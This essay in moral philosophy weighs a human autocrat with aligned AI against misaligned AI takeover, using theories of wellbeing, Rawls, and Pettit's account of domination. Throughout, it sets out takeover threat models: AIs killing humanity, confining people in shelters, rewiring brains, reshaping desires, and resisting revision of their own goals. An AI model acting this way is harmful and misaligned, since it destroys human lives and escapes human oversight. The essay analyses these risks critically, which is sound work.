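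AIs can also learn goals that nobody expected. In one case, a system that was supposed to recognise skin cancer learned to look for rulers, because doctors had often placed one beside a tumour before photographing it. Researchers worked out what had gone wrong, but a much more complex system might have goals that make no sense to anyone.

One critic thought an AI would be much more likely than a human to cause extinction. The critic argued that hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, and that most of what people want once they are fed and safe, such as love or obedience, involves other people. Another commenter was less sure, because no human has ever had the power to replace everyone else. This commenter thought Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he had not needed anyone's cooperation, and that a ruler today might come to prefer AI companions. The critic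 replied that even then the survivors would have some hope of a better future, which extinction would rule out.

For ordinary people alive now, the risk of extinction is the strongest reply to Davidson. He mostly asks who would make better use of the long-run future, including the resources of space. An AI could make better use of that future than a human would in most cases and still kill everyone on Earth in a quarter of them.

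His comparison may also not fit an existing ruling party. Davidson worries about the kind of person who decides to seize the world. The Chinese Communist Party already governs China, so staying in power until superintelligence arrived would be much weaker evidence about its leaders' characters than seizing power would be. People can also judge the party by its record, which includes the detention camps in Xinjiang and the payments to the rural poor. Davidson's worry would apply again if one leader used AI to push the rest of the party aside, or if the party used it to conquer other countries.

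## How theories of wellbeing rank the two futures

Most people would rather live comfortably without a vote than be dead. How much worse death would be, and whether someone living comfortably without a vote has lost anything important, depend on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is good for someone in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Money doesn't count, because it is good only for what people can do with it. Political freedom might not count either, if it is good only because free people tend to live longer or feel safer.

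Hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory rank AI futures differently, as three cases illustrate. In a comfortable autocracy, a ruler with aligned AI gives everyone good health and a pleasant home. In a comfortable takeover, misaligned AIs do the same. In a lethal takeover, misaligned AIs kill everyone.

### Hedonism

Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, thought that the value of a pleasure depends mainly on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Suppose a woman in a free future would live to 100 and feel, on average, 7 on a scale where 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Her life would contain 700 units of pleasure. Under the autocrat she would have the same health and friends, but irritation at having no vote would lower her average to 6.9 and her total to 690. On this view, losing self-government lowers her wellbeing by 1.4 percent, or not at all if she never thinks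 about politics.

Hedonists still have good reason to fear a police state, since the pain of torture and the dread of arrest are among the worst feelings. They would also object to petty restrictions that made people miserable. But if a ruler could stay in power without frightening anyone, a hedonist would find little wrong with life under him.

A hedonist would therefore rank the comfortable autocracy and the comfortable takeover about equal, and might prefer the takeover. Rulers hold grudges, and an AI whose goal was to make humans feel good might do far more for them than any ruler would. It could alter their brains so that they always felt wonderful. If an AI rewired people's brains to make them love it, Greenblatt would count those people as dead, but by Bentham's measure they could be better off than anyone in the free future.

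Many people find this conclusion degrading, and the Victorian writer Thomas Carlyle called Bentham's view a philosophy for swine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the complaint with a choice between eighty years of a full human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only very faint pleasure but can live as long as you like. If pleasures add up, a long enough oyster life is better. A human life with 7 units of pleasure a year would total 560, and an oyster that felt 0.01 units a year would pass that total after 56,000 years. An AI that kept people as mildly contented pets for an extremely long time would give them something like the oyster's life.

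John Stuart Mill, another hedonist, replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the people who should judge them are those who have tried both kinds. He thought no amount of animal pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading a great writer. *On Liberty* (1859) also counts individuality as one of the elements of wellbeing. If arguing about how to run one's town is a higher pleasure, a follower of Mill could rank both comfortable futures well below the free one. But people under a mild autocrat could still read, think and fall in love. And if elections had ended long before they were born, they couldn't be Mill's judges, because they would have tried only one kind of life.

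### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who described an imaginary "experience machine" in 1974. It can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you don't remember entering and think it is all real. In a later version, you must choose whether to spend the rest of your life in the machine. Nozick thought entering would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

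Most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 percent refused in a study by Dan Weijers, and 71 percent in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Philosophers long took this reaction as proof that something other than feelings is good for us.

Later experiments made the experience machine argument less convincing. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave it. In one version, only 13 percent chose reality, but that figure exaggerates the effect because their real life was in a maximum-security prison. When De Brigard said only that real life would be different, about half chose it. Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55 percent chose the machine.

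Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that people refuse the experience machine mainly because they irrationally prefer things to stay as they are. In his own study, about a third of those who refused also ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. The same preference for the familiar could affect how people judge political futures. A Dane appalled by the comfortable autocracy and a subject of the autocrat appalled by elections may both just be attached to what they know.

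Roger Crisp and Eden Lin avoid this problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. A hedonist has to call them equally good, and most people think the real one is better. But the real life is just as pleasant, so anyone who suspects even slightly that reality matters should choose it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the real life also does some good for other people, which may make it seem better for the person living it than it is. The experience machine is a reason to doubt hedonism but doesn't refute it.

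Nozick's experience machine tests whether reality matters rather than whether freedom does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved the people who live in a simulation. Viewers may reject that life because they don't want to be slaves. That reason doesn't apply to Nozick's later version of the machine, which friendly aliens run.

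A test of freedom would keep reality the same and change only who holds power. Two women could have days that feel identical, though one lives in a democracy and the other under an autocrat. Neither ever votes, and no official ever bothers them. A hedonist has to say their lives are equally good. Anyone who thinks the woman in the democracy is better off should doubt hedonism, although here too choosing the democracy means giving up no pleasure.

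Nozick's objection applies more directly if the ruler deceives people. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all using him. A woman who adores her ruler is in much the same position if he secretly despises her. Nesov thinks AIs might deny people direct access to the physical world after a takeover, which could come even closer to Nozick's machine.

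Some hedonists accept that the deceived businessman has lost nothing. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* starts from the principle that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects how their life feels. If this is right, an autocrat's subject who is content for her whole life has lost nothing either, however little power she has.

### Desire theory

A desire theorist judges wellbeing by whether people actually get what they want. Suppose the autocrat holds elections, televises a fair count and secretly ignores the result. A citizen who wants to choose her government, and thinks she has, feels as good as a real voter. A hedonist would say the fake election is as good for her as a real one, but a desire theorist would disagree because she did not get what she wanted.

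Not every desire can count equally toward wellbeing. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, an adolescent is so angry at his mother for keeping him home from a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself. Satisfying that desire would not be good for him, so desire theorists look at what someone wants over a whole life.

Even then, adding up satisfied desires gives implausible results. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you want it badly every morning, and that you can always get for free. Taking it would give you thousands of satisfied desires, but few people would think it improved your life. A ruler could do something similar by making everyone crave his daily broadcast and then airing it every day. To avoid this result, a desire theorist can give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the wish not to be an addict.

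By this standard, people who knew democracy and want it back would be worse off in both comfortable futures, but the size of the loss would depend on how much they wanted other things. Someone who mainly wanted to see her grandchildren grow up would have most of what she wanted. Some desires would be satisfied in only one of the two futures. A patriotic Chinese man might want China to be ruled by Chinese people and not care much about elections, in which case the party's rule would satisfy him but the AI's would not.

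People born later may not want to vote. They resemble an orphan in another of the encyclopedia's examples, who grew up in a monastery. When someone offers him work outside as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay a monk because he has no idea what the other lives are like. If only his actual desires matter, he lacks nothing, even though he might be happier as a gardener. The same would be true of a contented population that had never heard of elections.

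Many desire theorists answer that only informed desires count, meaning those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. On this view, satisfying people's desire to keep the autocrat does them no good if they have it only because they believe his lies about democracy.

The appeal to informed desires helps less with people who don't want a vote but would want one if they knew more. Giving someone a thing they don't want satisfies no desire, so it can't benefit them on a strict desire theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a philosopher who says it does benefit them has adopted an objective-list theory, and is using informed desires only to identify what belongs on the list. An informed-desire theorist can therefore say that the ignorant subject gains less than she thinks from her life under the ruler, but not that she has lost something by having no vote.

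### When a ruler or an AI shapes what people want

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too green to eat. Jon Elster uses the fox to explain adaptive preferences in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). If all that matters is whether people get what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But it is circular to justify keeping them from him by citing a preference he formed only because he couldn't have them.

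Elster distinguishes this from what he calls character planning. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do, knows what she is doing and may become freer by it, whereas the fox does not know why his taste has changed. Elster also suggests that if a person is free to act otherwise, what she wants can't be merely the result of having no choice. By this test, someone who praises the Emirati monarchy while holding a French passport is easier to take at her word than someone who has nowhere else to go, and nobody would pass if one ruler or one AI controlled the world.

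A superintelligence could shape desires much more precisely than a vineyard does. Zinke notes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that you can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Changing the preference is sometimes kind, as when a friend helps someone get over a hopeless love. But a ruler who didn't want to hold elections could have his AI design schools, films and chatbots that left people with no wish to vote, which would be much easier than governing as they wished. An AI that had taken over could do the same, and might go further by making people want to live in a shelter.

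According to the preface to the reissue of Elster's book, if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything anyone did to them would satisfy those preferences, so an instruction to satisfy them would not favour any action over another. A desire theorist would then have to rank the free future, the comfortable autocracy and a cramped shelter as equally good, as long as the people in each wanted to be there.

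In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of a woman who put up with her husband's violence. The woman thought the violence was painful and bad, but that women had to bear such things. It did not occur to her that she had rights that he was violating. Nussbaum argues that a preference to put up with abuse should not carry the same weight in public policy as a preference to defend one's own body.

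Critics of Nussbaum reply that women like this don't prefer their situation. They make the best of bad options and would leave if they had somewhere to go, so an ordinary desire theorist can already explain why they are badly off. The same is true of many people under an autocrat. If a man joins the ruling party to get his daughter into a good school, we can infer what he wants for her, but little about whether he likes one-party rule.

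The reply works less well for people whose desires really have changed. Critics say such people are usually better off if they get what they now want, which seems right if nothing better is available. An elderly monk who loves his monastery should probably stay there. It is also arrogant to dismiss contentment whenever it surprises an outsider. Many disabled people say they are happy with their lives, and philosophers who call their preferences adaptive may simply not believe them. We should judge a desire by how someone came to have it, as well as by whether it looks strange. By that test, a ruler who designed people's desires to suit himself could not cite their satisfaction as evidence that he had treated them well. The Beijing students got used to uncensored news and then paid to keep it, which shows that at least some such desires can change quickly.

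### Objective lists and capabilities

An objective-list theorist can say that the contented subject is missing something, whatever she feels or wants. These lists usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, such as James Griffin and Connie Rosati, add personal autonomy.

People could keep some personal autonomy in either comfortable future, but they would lose nearly all of it in confinement. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life. He has enough food and is not in much pain, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear. Although he makes choices all day, he has almost no control over his life. A person whom an AI kept healthy in a sealed shelter might have little more control than he does.

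Lists of what makes a life good include self-government less often. One argument for including it comes from Aristotle, who thought humans are by nature political animals. If a good life is one that develops human nature, someone who never takes part in public decisions has left part of it undeveloped. But a single vote among a hundred million gives a person almost no control, and about a third of eligible Americans don't vote even for president. It would be odd to conclude that their lives must be going worse. A person can value living in a self-governing society without taking part in its decisions, but then the benefit to each individual is harder to identify.

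Critics call objective lists elitist, because a philosopher can claim that something is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, in which something on the list, such as friendship, is good for you only if you also want or enjoy it. This removes the elitism but brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. If a ruler made his subjects indifferent to freedom, the theory would imply that freedom was no longer good for them.

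Amartya Sen's capability approach gives freedom a larger role. He asks what a person is really able to do and be, not only what they end up with. A rich man who fasts may eat as little as a poor man who starves, but the rich man could eat. Sen would see a difference between a woman who ignores politics because it bores her and one who ignores it because she has no choice, even if they spend their evenings the same way.

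In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen gives three reasons to value political freedom. It is part of a life that people have reason to want, it makes governments pay attention, and it lets people work out together what they need. An autocrat could use AI to learn what everyone lacked, but people would still not be free to take part in political decisions. Sen did not fix a list of capabilities or their weights because he wanted the public to debate them. Under an autocrat, the public could not hold that debate and act on the result.

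In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* and her related books, Nussbaum lists ten items, among them life, bodily health, practical reason (being able to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life), and control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics. She holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each, and that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. Both comfortable futures would therefore fail to meet her standard, however rich people were. A lethal takeover would deprive people of all ten. Nussbaum meant the list as a standard for governments rather than a complete account of wellbeing, so failing to meet it does not show how bad a life is.

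In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) goes further and calls the loss of autonomy a harm that no reward can make up for. He recalls how slave owners in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happy, and how Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that enslaved people sang most when they were most unhappy. A hedonist could accept Douglass's reply, because it says only that the slave owners were wrong about how people felt. It doesn't show that someone who really was happy would have lost something that nothing could make up for. Taken literally, Krook's principle would also mean refusing a cure for cancer if getting it required giving up one small choice. Even if nothing can make up for lost autonomy, it doesn't follow that death is better, because the dead have no autonomy either.

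In his main example, Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He expects that people would let it choose their dinners, jobs and partners, because it would choose better than they do, and that they would gradually lose the skill of deciding for themselves. This could happen in a democracy as easily as under an autocrat, so a free future might have less of an advantage in personal autonomy than its defenders assume.

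### Whether death harms the person who dies

None of these theories can place a lethal takeover without a further claim about death. They describe how well a life goes while someone is living it, and a dead person has no pleasures, desires or friendships. It may seem obvious that this is bad, but the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that it isn't:

1. Something can be bad for a person only while that person exists.
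2. A dead person does not exist.
3. Being dead is therefore not bad for anyone.

Dying can still hurt, and so can expecting to die or losing someone else. But if an AI killed everyone on Earth in their sleep in the same second, nobody would suffer. An Epicurean would have to say that this was neither better nor worse for the people it killed than a long and comfortable life under the autocrat would have been, since on this view death can't be ranked against life.

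Most philosophers prefer the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in his essay *Death* (1970). On this account, death is bad for someone because of the life they would otherwise have had. The harm is the value of the life they would have lived minus the value of the life they did live. In the example from Bentham, a woman who dies at 80 instead of 100 loses twenty years at 7 units a year, or 140 units. Her granddaughter would lose 560 units if she died at 20. Better medicine would make both losses larger, because both women would have had longer to live.

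How much the granddaughter loses by dying also depends on the life she would otherwise have had. If she would have lived eighty years under the comfortable autocracy, at 6.9 units a year, she loses 552 units. She would lose only 8 by living under the autocrat instead of in a free country. A hedonist who accepted the deprivation account would therefore prefer a guaranteed autocracy to a free future in which the granddaughter had more than about a 1.4 percent chance (8/560) of dying now. But if the ruler would have tortured her for eighty years, her wellbeing would have been below zero and an early death would have been better for her.

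Epicureans ask when death harms the person who dies, since there seems to be no moment at which she is worse off. One answer is that the harm takes place during the years she would have enjoyed. Another is that the comparison is between two whole lives and needs no date, just as a person can have had a shorter career than her sister without this happening at any particular moment. The Roman poet Lucretius asked why we should mind missing the centuries after our death when nobody minds having missed the centuries before their birth. Nagel answered that someone born much earlier would have been a different person, whereas the same person could have died later.

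A hedonist can hold both the deprivation account and Bramble's principle that harm must affect how a life feels, because death changes how much feeling a life contains by stopping it. The principle therefore doesn't have to lead to the Epicurean view that death isn't bad for the person who dies.

Desire theorists have another reason to count death as a harm. Bernard Williams pointed out that some desires give people a reason to stay alive, not just a reason to do something while they are alive. A father who wants to see his daughter grow up, for example, does not get what he wanted if he dies. Uncomfortably, this also implies that if a ruler could shape people's desires and left them with no wishes about the future, killing them would harm them much less. The deprivation account avoids this if it measures the loss by the good years they would have had, rather than by what they currently want.

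An objective-list theorist who accepts the deprivation account can add that people who die lose everything on the list, including any chance of regaining self-government. So under all three theories, a lethal takeover is worse for people now alive than the comfortable autocracy, if death deprives them of something and life under the ruler is worth living. Whether it is also bad that future people would never exist is a separate question, because people who never exist cannot be deprived of anything.

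### What separates the futures when neither has self-government

A crude scoring system for an objective-list theorist shows how self-government affects the ranking. The weights and scores are invented, and the last column describes a takeover in which AIs keep people in sealed shelters.

| | Free future | Comfortable autocracy | Comfortable takeover | Confinement |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Health and comfort | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
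| Friends, family and knowledge | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Personal autonomy | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Self-government | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 | 55 |

If we raise the weight of self-government from 10 to 55 and halve all the others, the free future still scores 100, but the comfortable autocracy and the comfortable takeover both fall to 42.5, and confinement falls to 27.5. Valuing self-government more makes both futures look much worse next to the free one without changing their order.

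Someone who thinks an autocrat would be better or worse than an AI must therefore base that view on something else, such as survival, comfort or personal autonomy.

### How much takeover risk is worth accepting

The values of a free future (L), an autocratic one (A) and a takeover (T) determine how much takeover risk is worth accepting to avoid autocracy. Suppose that racing to build superintelligence first removes a probability p of autocracy but adds a probability r of takeover. Since the three probabilities must still add up to one, the probability of the free future changes by p − r. The gain in expected value is

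(p − r) × L − p × A + r × T = p × (L − A) − r × (L − T)

Racing breaks even when the gain is zero, which happens when

r / p = (L − A) / (L − T)

The right-hand side is the exchange rate between the two risks. The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In this example, L is 100 and T is 0.

| Value of the autocracy (A) | Exchange rate | Most takeover risk worth adding to cut autocracy by 10 points |
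|--|--|--|
| 70 | 0.3 | 3 points |
| 20 | 0.8 | 8 points |
| −20 | 1.2 | 12 points |

A hedonist who expected a mild ruler might put A in the high nineties and accept almost no extra takeover risk. An objective-list theorist who gave self-government great weight might put A at 20.

In the last row, A is below T. If T is 0 because everyone dies, a negative A means that life under the ruler is worse than no life at all. Cutting the chance of autocracy by ten points is then worth up to twelve points of added takeover risk, even though the free future becomes two points less likely. The exchange rate is also 1.2 if T is 50, because people would live fairly well under the AI, and A is 40.

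The rate depends only on the relative positions of the three values, so adding the same number to all of them, or doubling them all, leaves it unchanged. But the formula needs a value for T, which an Epicurean cannot supply for people who die in the takeover. It also assumes that T is below L. A hedonist who thought an AI would fill the world with bliss might reject that assumption, and would then see no reason to avoid a takeover.

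T should be an average over the possible outcomes of a takeover. Suppose that half of all people die, which is Greenblatt's rough guess, and that the survivors live as well as they would have under the autocrat. If A is 70, then T is 35 and the exchange rate rises from 0.3 to 0.46. If A is 20, then T is 10 and the rate is 0.89. It would be inconsistent to score the autocracy at 20 because its people cannot vote but score takeover survivors at 70 because they are comfortable.

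T could also be higher if AIs themselves can live well or badly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing systems, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans, may have wellbeing according to leading theories, perhaps without being conscious. Someone who counted that wellbeing might value a world full of flourishing AIs, but the takeover would be no better for the humans who died in it.

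If survivors live equally well in both futures and their lives are worth living, it is never worth accepting more than one point of takeover risk to remove one point of autocracy risk, because the takeover adds deaths and nothing to offset them. Accepting more makes sense only if the ruler is expected to treat people much worse than the AI would treat its survivors. For example, if the takeover would kill half of humanity and leave the rest with lives worth 70, life under the ruler would have to be worth less than 35.

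## Reasons to value freedom apart from wellbeing

Those exchange rates are based only on how well people's lives go in each future. But people can apparently be wronged without being made worse off. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your home while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You never find out, and you lose nothing. Most people think he has wronged you anyway, because it was up to you who slept there.

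An autocrat might wrong his subjects even if they are all healthy, content and uninterested in voting. This claim goes further than saying that autonomy is part of a good life, since it would hold even if their lives were as good as any free person's. But it is hard to explain what they could complain about.

### Rawls's priority of liberty

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it, for example whether they would be rich or poor, or what religion they would follow. He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of thought, conscience and association, the right to vote, and the protection of the law. The second allows economic inequality only if everyone has a fair chance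 at the best positions and the inequality benefits the worst off as much as possible.

Rawls (1981) argues in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* that a government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, never to make people richer. For example, it may not deny a group the vote on the grounds that the group might block policies needed for economic growth. The rule applies even if the people who lose the liberty are the ones who get the money.

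Rawls also holds that an agreement to give up these liberties has no legal force, however voluntary it is, and that even an overwhelming and lasting majority can't justly take a basic liberty away from everyone. So he could accept that most Chinese people sincerely support the party and still deny that this makes one-party rule just.

John Rawls argues that citizens have two capacities that matter more than their other interests. They can understand and act on a sense of justice, and they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. They need the basic liberties to develop and use both. Someone who didn't know what religion she would follow would not agree to let a government ban hers in return for a higher income.

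### What abundance does to Rawls's condition

For Rawls, the priority of liberty holds only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society could establish the basic liberties and people could fully use them if the political will existed. These conditions depend on a society's culture, its experience of running institutions and its wealth, though he says the economic level "need not be especially high". In a society without these conditions, he allows a government to restrict liberties, but only if this is necessary for everyone to enjoy them later.

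China's government might have appealed to this exception in 1978, when nearly everyone in the countryside was poor. It would have had to show that one-party rule was necessary, even though India had held elections for a quarter of a century at about the same level of income. An autocrat whose AI had made everyone comfortable couldn't appeal to poverty. He also couldn't claim a lack of political will, since the decision would be his.

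Rawls holds that once conditions are good enough, liberty takes priority over wealth, and becoming a hundred times richer makes no further difference to that priority. In 1971, in a passage quoted in *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*, a university course handout, he had argued that as people's living standards rise, further economic gains matter less to them and their interest in liberty grows stronger. He later called this argument a mistake because it treats liberty and wealth as goods that people trade against each other.

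The correction matters if AI can offer more than luxuries. Suppose a ruler offered everyone two hundred extra years of healthy life in return for their political liberties. Those years might be worth almost as much to a rich person as to a poor one, so the 1971 argument might not give even the rich a reason to refuse. The ranking would, but many people will find it hard to believe that political liberties are worth more than two hundred years of healthy life.

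The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted the ranking for a similar reason. He compared the worst positions a person could end up in with and without the ranking. The worst position without it might be that of someone who desperately wants the lost liberties and cares nothing for the extra wealth. The worst position with it is that of someone at the bottom of the economy, "just prosperous enough to bring the priority rule into operation", who would gladly trade political liberty for more money. Hart did not think every rational person would fear the first position more. Abundance weakens his objection, because nobody would be poor, but some people would still want their liberties back.

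Abundance could also undermine the favourable conditions that Rawls's argument requires. If people left every public decision to an AI for a century, they might forget how to run a city council. The ruler still couldn't use this as a permanent excuse for restricting freedom. Rawls allows restrictions only as a step towards freedom, so the ruler would have to let people relearn these skills.

Rawls addressed his theory to citizens of constitutional democracies, and he conceded to Hart that it relies on a liberal idea of the person. People who don't think of themselves as free and equal citizens may reject it. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls also argued that liberal countries should tolerate some undemocratic ones if they respect human rights, consult their people and allow dissent. An autocrat might meet that standard by letting people object and answering them seriously.

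### Domination by a kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. He thinks a slave isn't free even if his master is kind, never beats him and lets him go wherever he likes. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, the slave would be free for as long as his master stayed kind. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's comparison of freedom to open doors. The doors must be open, and there must also be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little effort or penalty.

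Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, which is that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if someone can do it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of those affected. A tax inspector interferes with people but doesn't dominate them if courts and voters control what she can do. A kindly master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him, because he could interfere at will.

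By this test, the woman of eighty is unfree even if the autocrat never bothers her, because he could clear her street tomorrow and nobody could make him consider her objections. She would also be unfree under an AI, however much it cared about her. Sparrow compares people under a friendly superintelligence to pets, and writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." Even an AI that asked people what they wanted would dominate them. Pettit thinks people must be able to contest decisions effectively, and for Sparrow the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, which nobody would have against a superintelligence.

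Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, a test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. People who depend on a ruler's goodwill have reason to flatter him. That is bad for their wellbeing, but in Pettit's view they would be unfree even if they never felt any need to flatter him.

By Sparrow's reasoning, an AI that obeys only because it wants to would dominate the autocrat too, as well as any elected parliament that used it, because it could stop obeying. People in the free future would then be free only if they had no superintelligence or had one that could not turn against them, which Sparrow doubts is possible. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that the usual remedy for domination is to reform an institution, for example by limiting its powers or replacing its officials. Such reforms don't address domination that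 comes from the gap in ability between humans and an AI. An autocrat's power over his subjects is easier to reform in principle, since he could hand control of the AI to an elected government.

The philosopher Adam Bales draws another distinction between the two futures in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where he uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Humans still have that influence if a single dictator decides everything on a whim, so the autocrat's subjects would be dominated but humanity would not be disenfranchised. After an AI takeover, both would be true. Rule by a human gives the woman no more control over her street, but it may matter to people who want humans to shape the future, whoever those humans are.

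### Whether a good master would be so bad

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, disagree with Pettit about what freedom is. They think it depends on what people can do and how likely others are to stop them. On their view, a slave with a kind master is usually still unfree because he must keep the master's goodwill, so he can't both insult the master and go where he likes. But if a ruler were certain never to interfere, his power alone would take away almost none of his subjects' freedom.

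Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but questions how bad this would be. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would dominate them too, yet many people hope such a God exists. Luck also imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. They destroy or enslave everyone they find unless their AI can act against their wishes, in which case it stops them. The future in which the AI stops them is better, although the humans in it are less free.

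Luck concludes that people should want to be as free as possible while still letting a good agent stop them when that is right. He compares the agent to parents, who need some unchecked power over their children to care for them properly, though he accepts that adults are different.

His examples show that domination may be worth accepting to prevent something terrible, but it can still be bad. They also assume a ruler who interferes only when it is right to, and Luck isn't confident that even a friendly AI would do that. An autocrat has no one to stop him when he is wrong, and a misaligned AI has goals that nobody chose for it.

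### Whether democracy matters in itself

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks autocracy is wrong because it is unequal. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the fact that people who live together need common rules but disagree about what the rules should be. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, and people understand their own lives better than other people's. If one person's judgement overrides everyone else's, the others have good reason to think he treats their interests as less important than his own.

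Christiano also thinks people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. They can see this from whether everyone has an equal say, but not from the society's policies, because they disagree about which policies are fair. If an autocrat gave everyone the same income and published the accounts, citizens would still know that only his opinion counted.

His case is still connected to wellbeing, because he thinks people have an interest in being recognised as equals. On his view, a contented subject who never felt slighted would still have lost something that mattered to her. Someone who doubts that she has lost anything can also doubt this part of his argument.

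Instrumentalists reply that democracy is valuable only for its results. Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), argues that a vote gives a person a small amount of power over others, and that nobody has a right to such power unless granting it leads to the best results. On this view, treating people as equals means giving their interests equal weight, which doesn't require giving them equal power. Nor does lacking a vote have to be insulting, since airline passengers don't feel insulted that they can't vote on how to land the plane.

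Passengers agree about where they want to land, but citizens can disagree about what their government should aim for. A superintelligence could be much better than voters at designing a tax to raise a given amount of money, and it could prove this. It would have more trouble proving that it was right about abortion or spending on the old, because people disagree about what a right answer would be. Instrumentalists also have reasons to oppose autocrats. If democracy prevents famines and removes bad rulers, those results are a strong argument for keeping it.

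Christiano's argument might be a stronger objection to rule by an autocrat than to rule by an AI. Under an autocrat, one person has a higher status than everyone else. After an AI takeover, humans could be equally powerless, so no person would have a higher status than another. That would be a comfort only if people object specifically to having a human superior, rather than to having any superior at all.

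### Dissent and moral progress

A comfortable future could also fall far short of what was possible. OscarD expects average welfare to be fairly high if China's ruling party dominates the future, but thinks such a future would probably miss most of the value it could have had. Over the past few centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. They are probably still making serious moral mistakes that few have noticed. A ruler who used AI to make today's values permanent would also preserve those mistakes.

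The far future might contain trillions of digital minds. If they could suffer and nobody was allowed to say so, their suffering could matter far more than human comfort.

The argument assumes that dissent helps societies find their errors. Few British people could vote in 1792, but they had enough civil liberty to organise, and nearly 400,000 signed petitions against the slave trade that year. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Autocrats can correct moral errors too. Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million Russian serfs by decree in 1861, four years before the United States abolished slavery after a civil war. But he acted partly because Russia had just lost the Crimean War and feared falling further behind its rivals, and a ruler who controlled the whole world would have no rivals to prompt such a reform.

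One commenter on OscarD's post objected that it treated the party's values as fixed, although they had changed massively more than once in the past century. OscarD replied that leaders could use superintelligence to lock in their values unless they chose not to. The largest of those changes came only after Mao died, and a ruler kept alive by AI might never be replaced.

Others questioned the claim that moral progress comes mainly from the West. One pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school of thought that judged actions by whether they benefited everyone and resembles modern utilitarianism. OscarD admitted that the comparison of Western and Chinese moral philosophy was based on an impression. The post makes a better argument when it cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal. This suggests the obstacle is China's system of government and not its culture.

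Another commenter noted that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is also common in the West. A researcher replied with an online survey of several countries, in which about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme punishment that lasts forever, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Careless answers can easily distort such results. Both figures are high enough to suggest that neither country should make its present values permanent.

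The most serious objection is that advanced AI may concentrate power everywhere. If a few people end up in charge in America too, its liberal institutions will matter less than whether those people want to become wiser. OscarD agreed that American democracy might not last, but preferred a country that might become an autocracy to one that already is one. The objection narrows the gap between the American future and the autocrat's only by making the American one look worse.

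A superintelligence could also do moral philosophy, perhaps better than any free society. But the ruler would have to ask it the right questions and accept answers he disliked, including that he should give up power. An AI that had taken over might be no more willing than the ruler to question its goals. If autocracy and AI takeover would both lose most of what a free future could achieve, the difference between them is small compared with that loss, and the exchange rate between the two risks moves close to one.

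### Future people

That conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. If 100 million people are born every year for the next million years, that will be 100 trillion people, more than ten thousand times the eight billion alive today.

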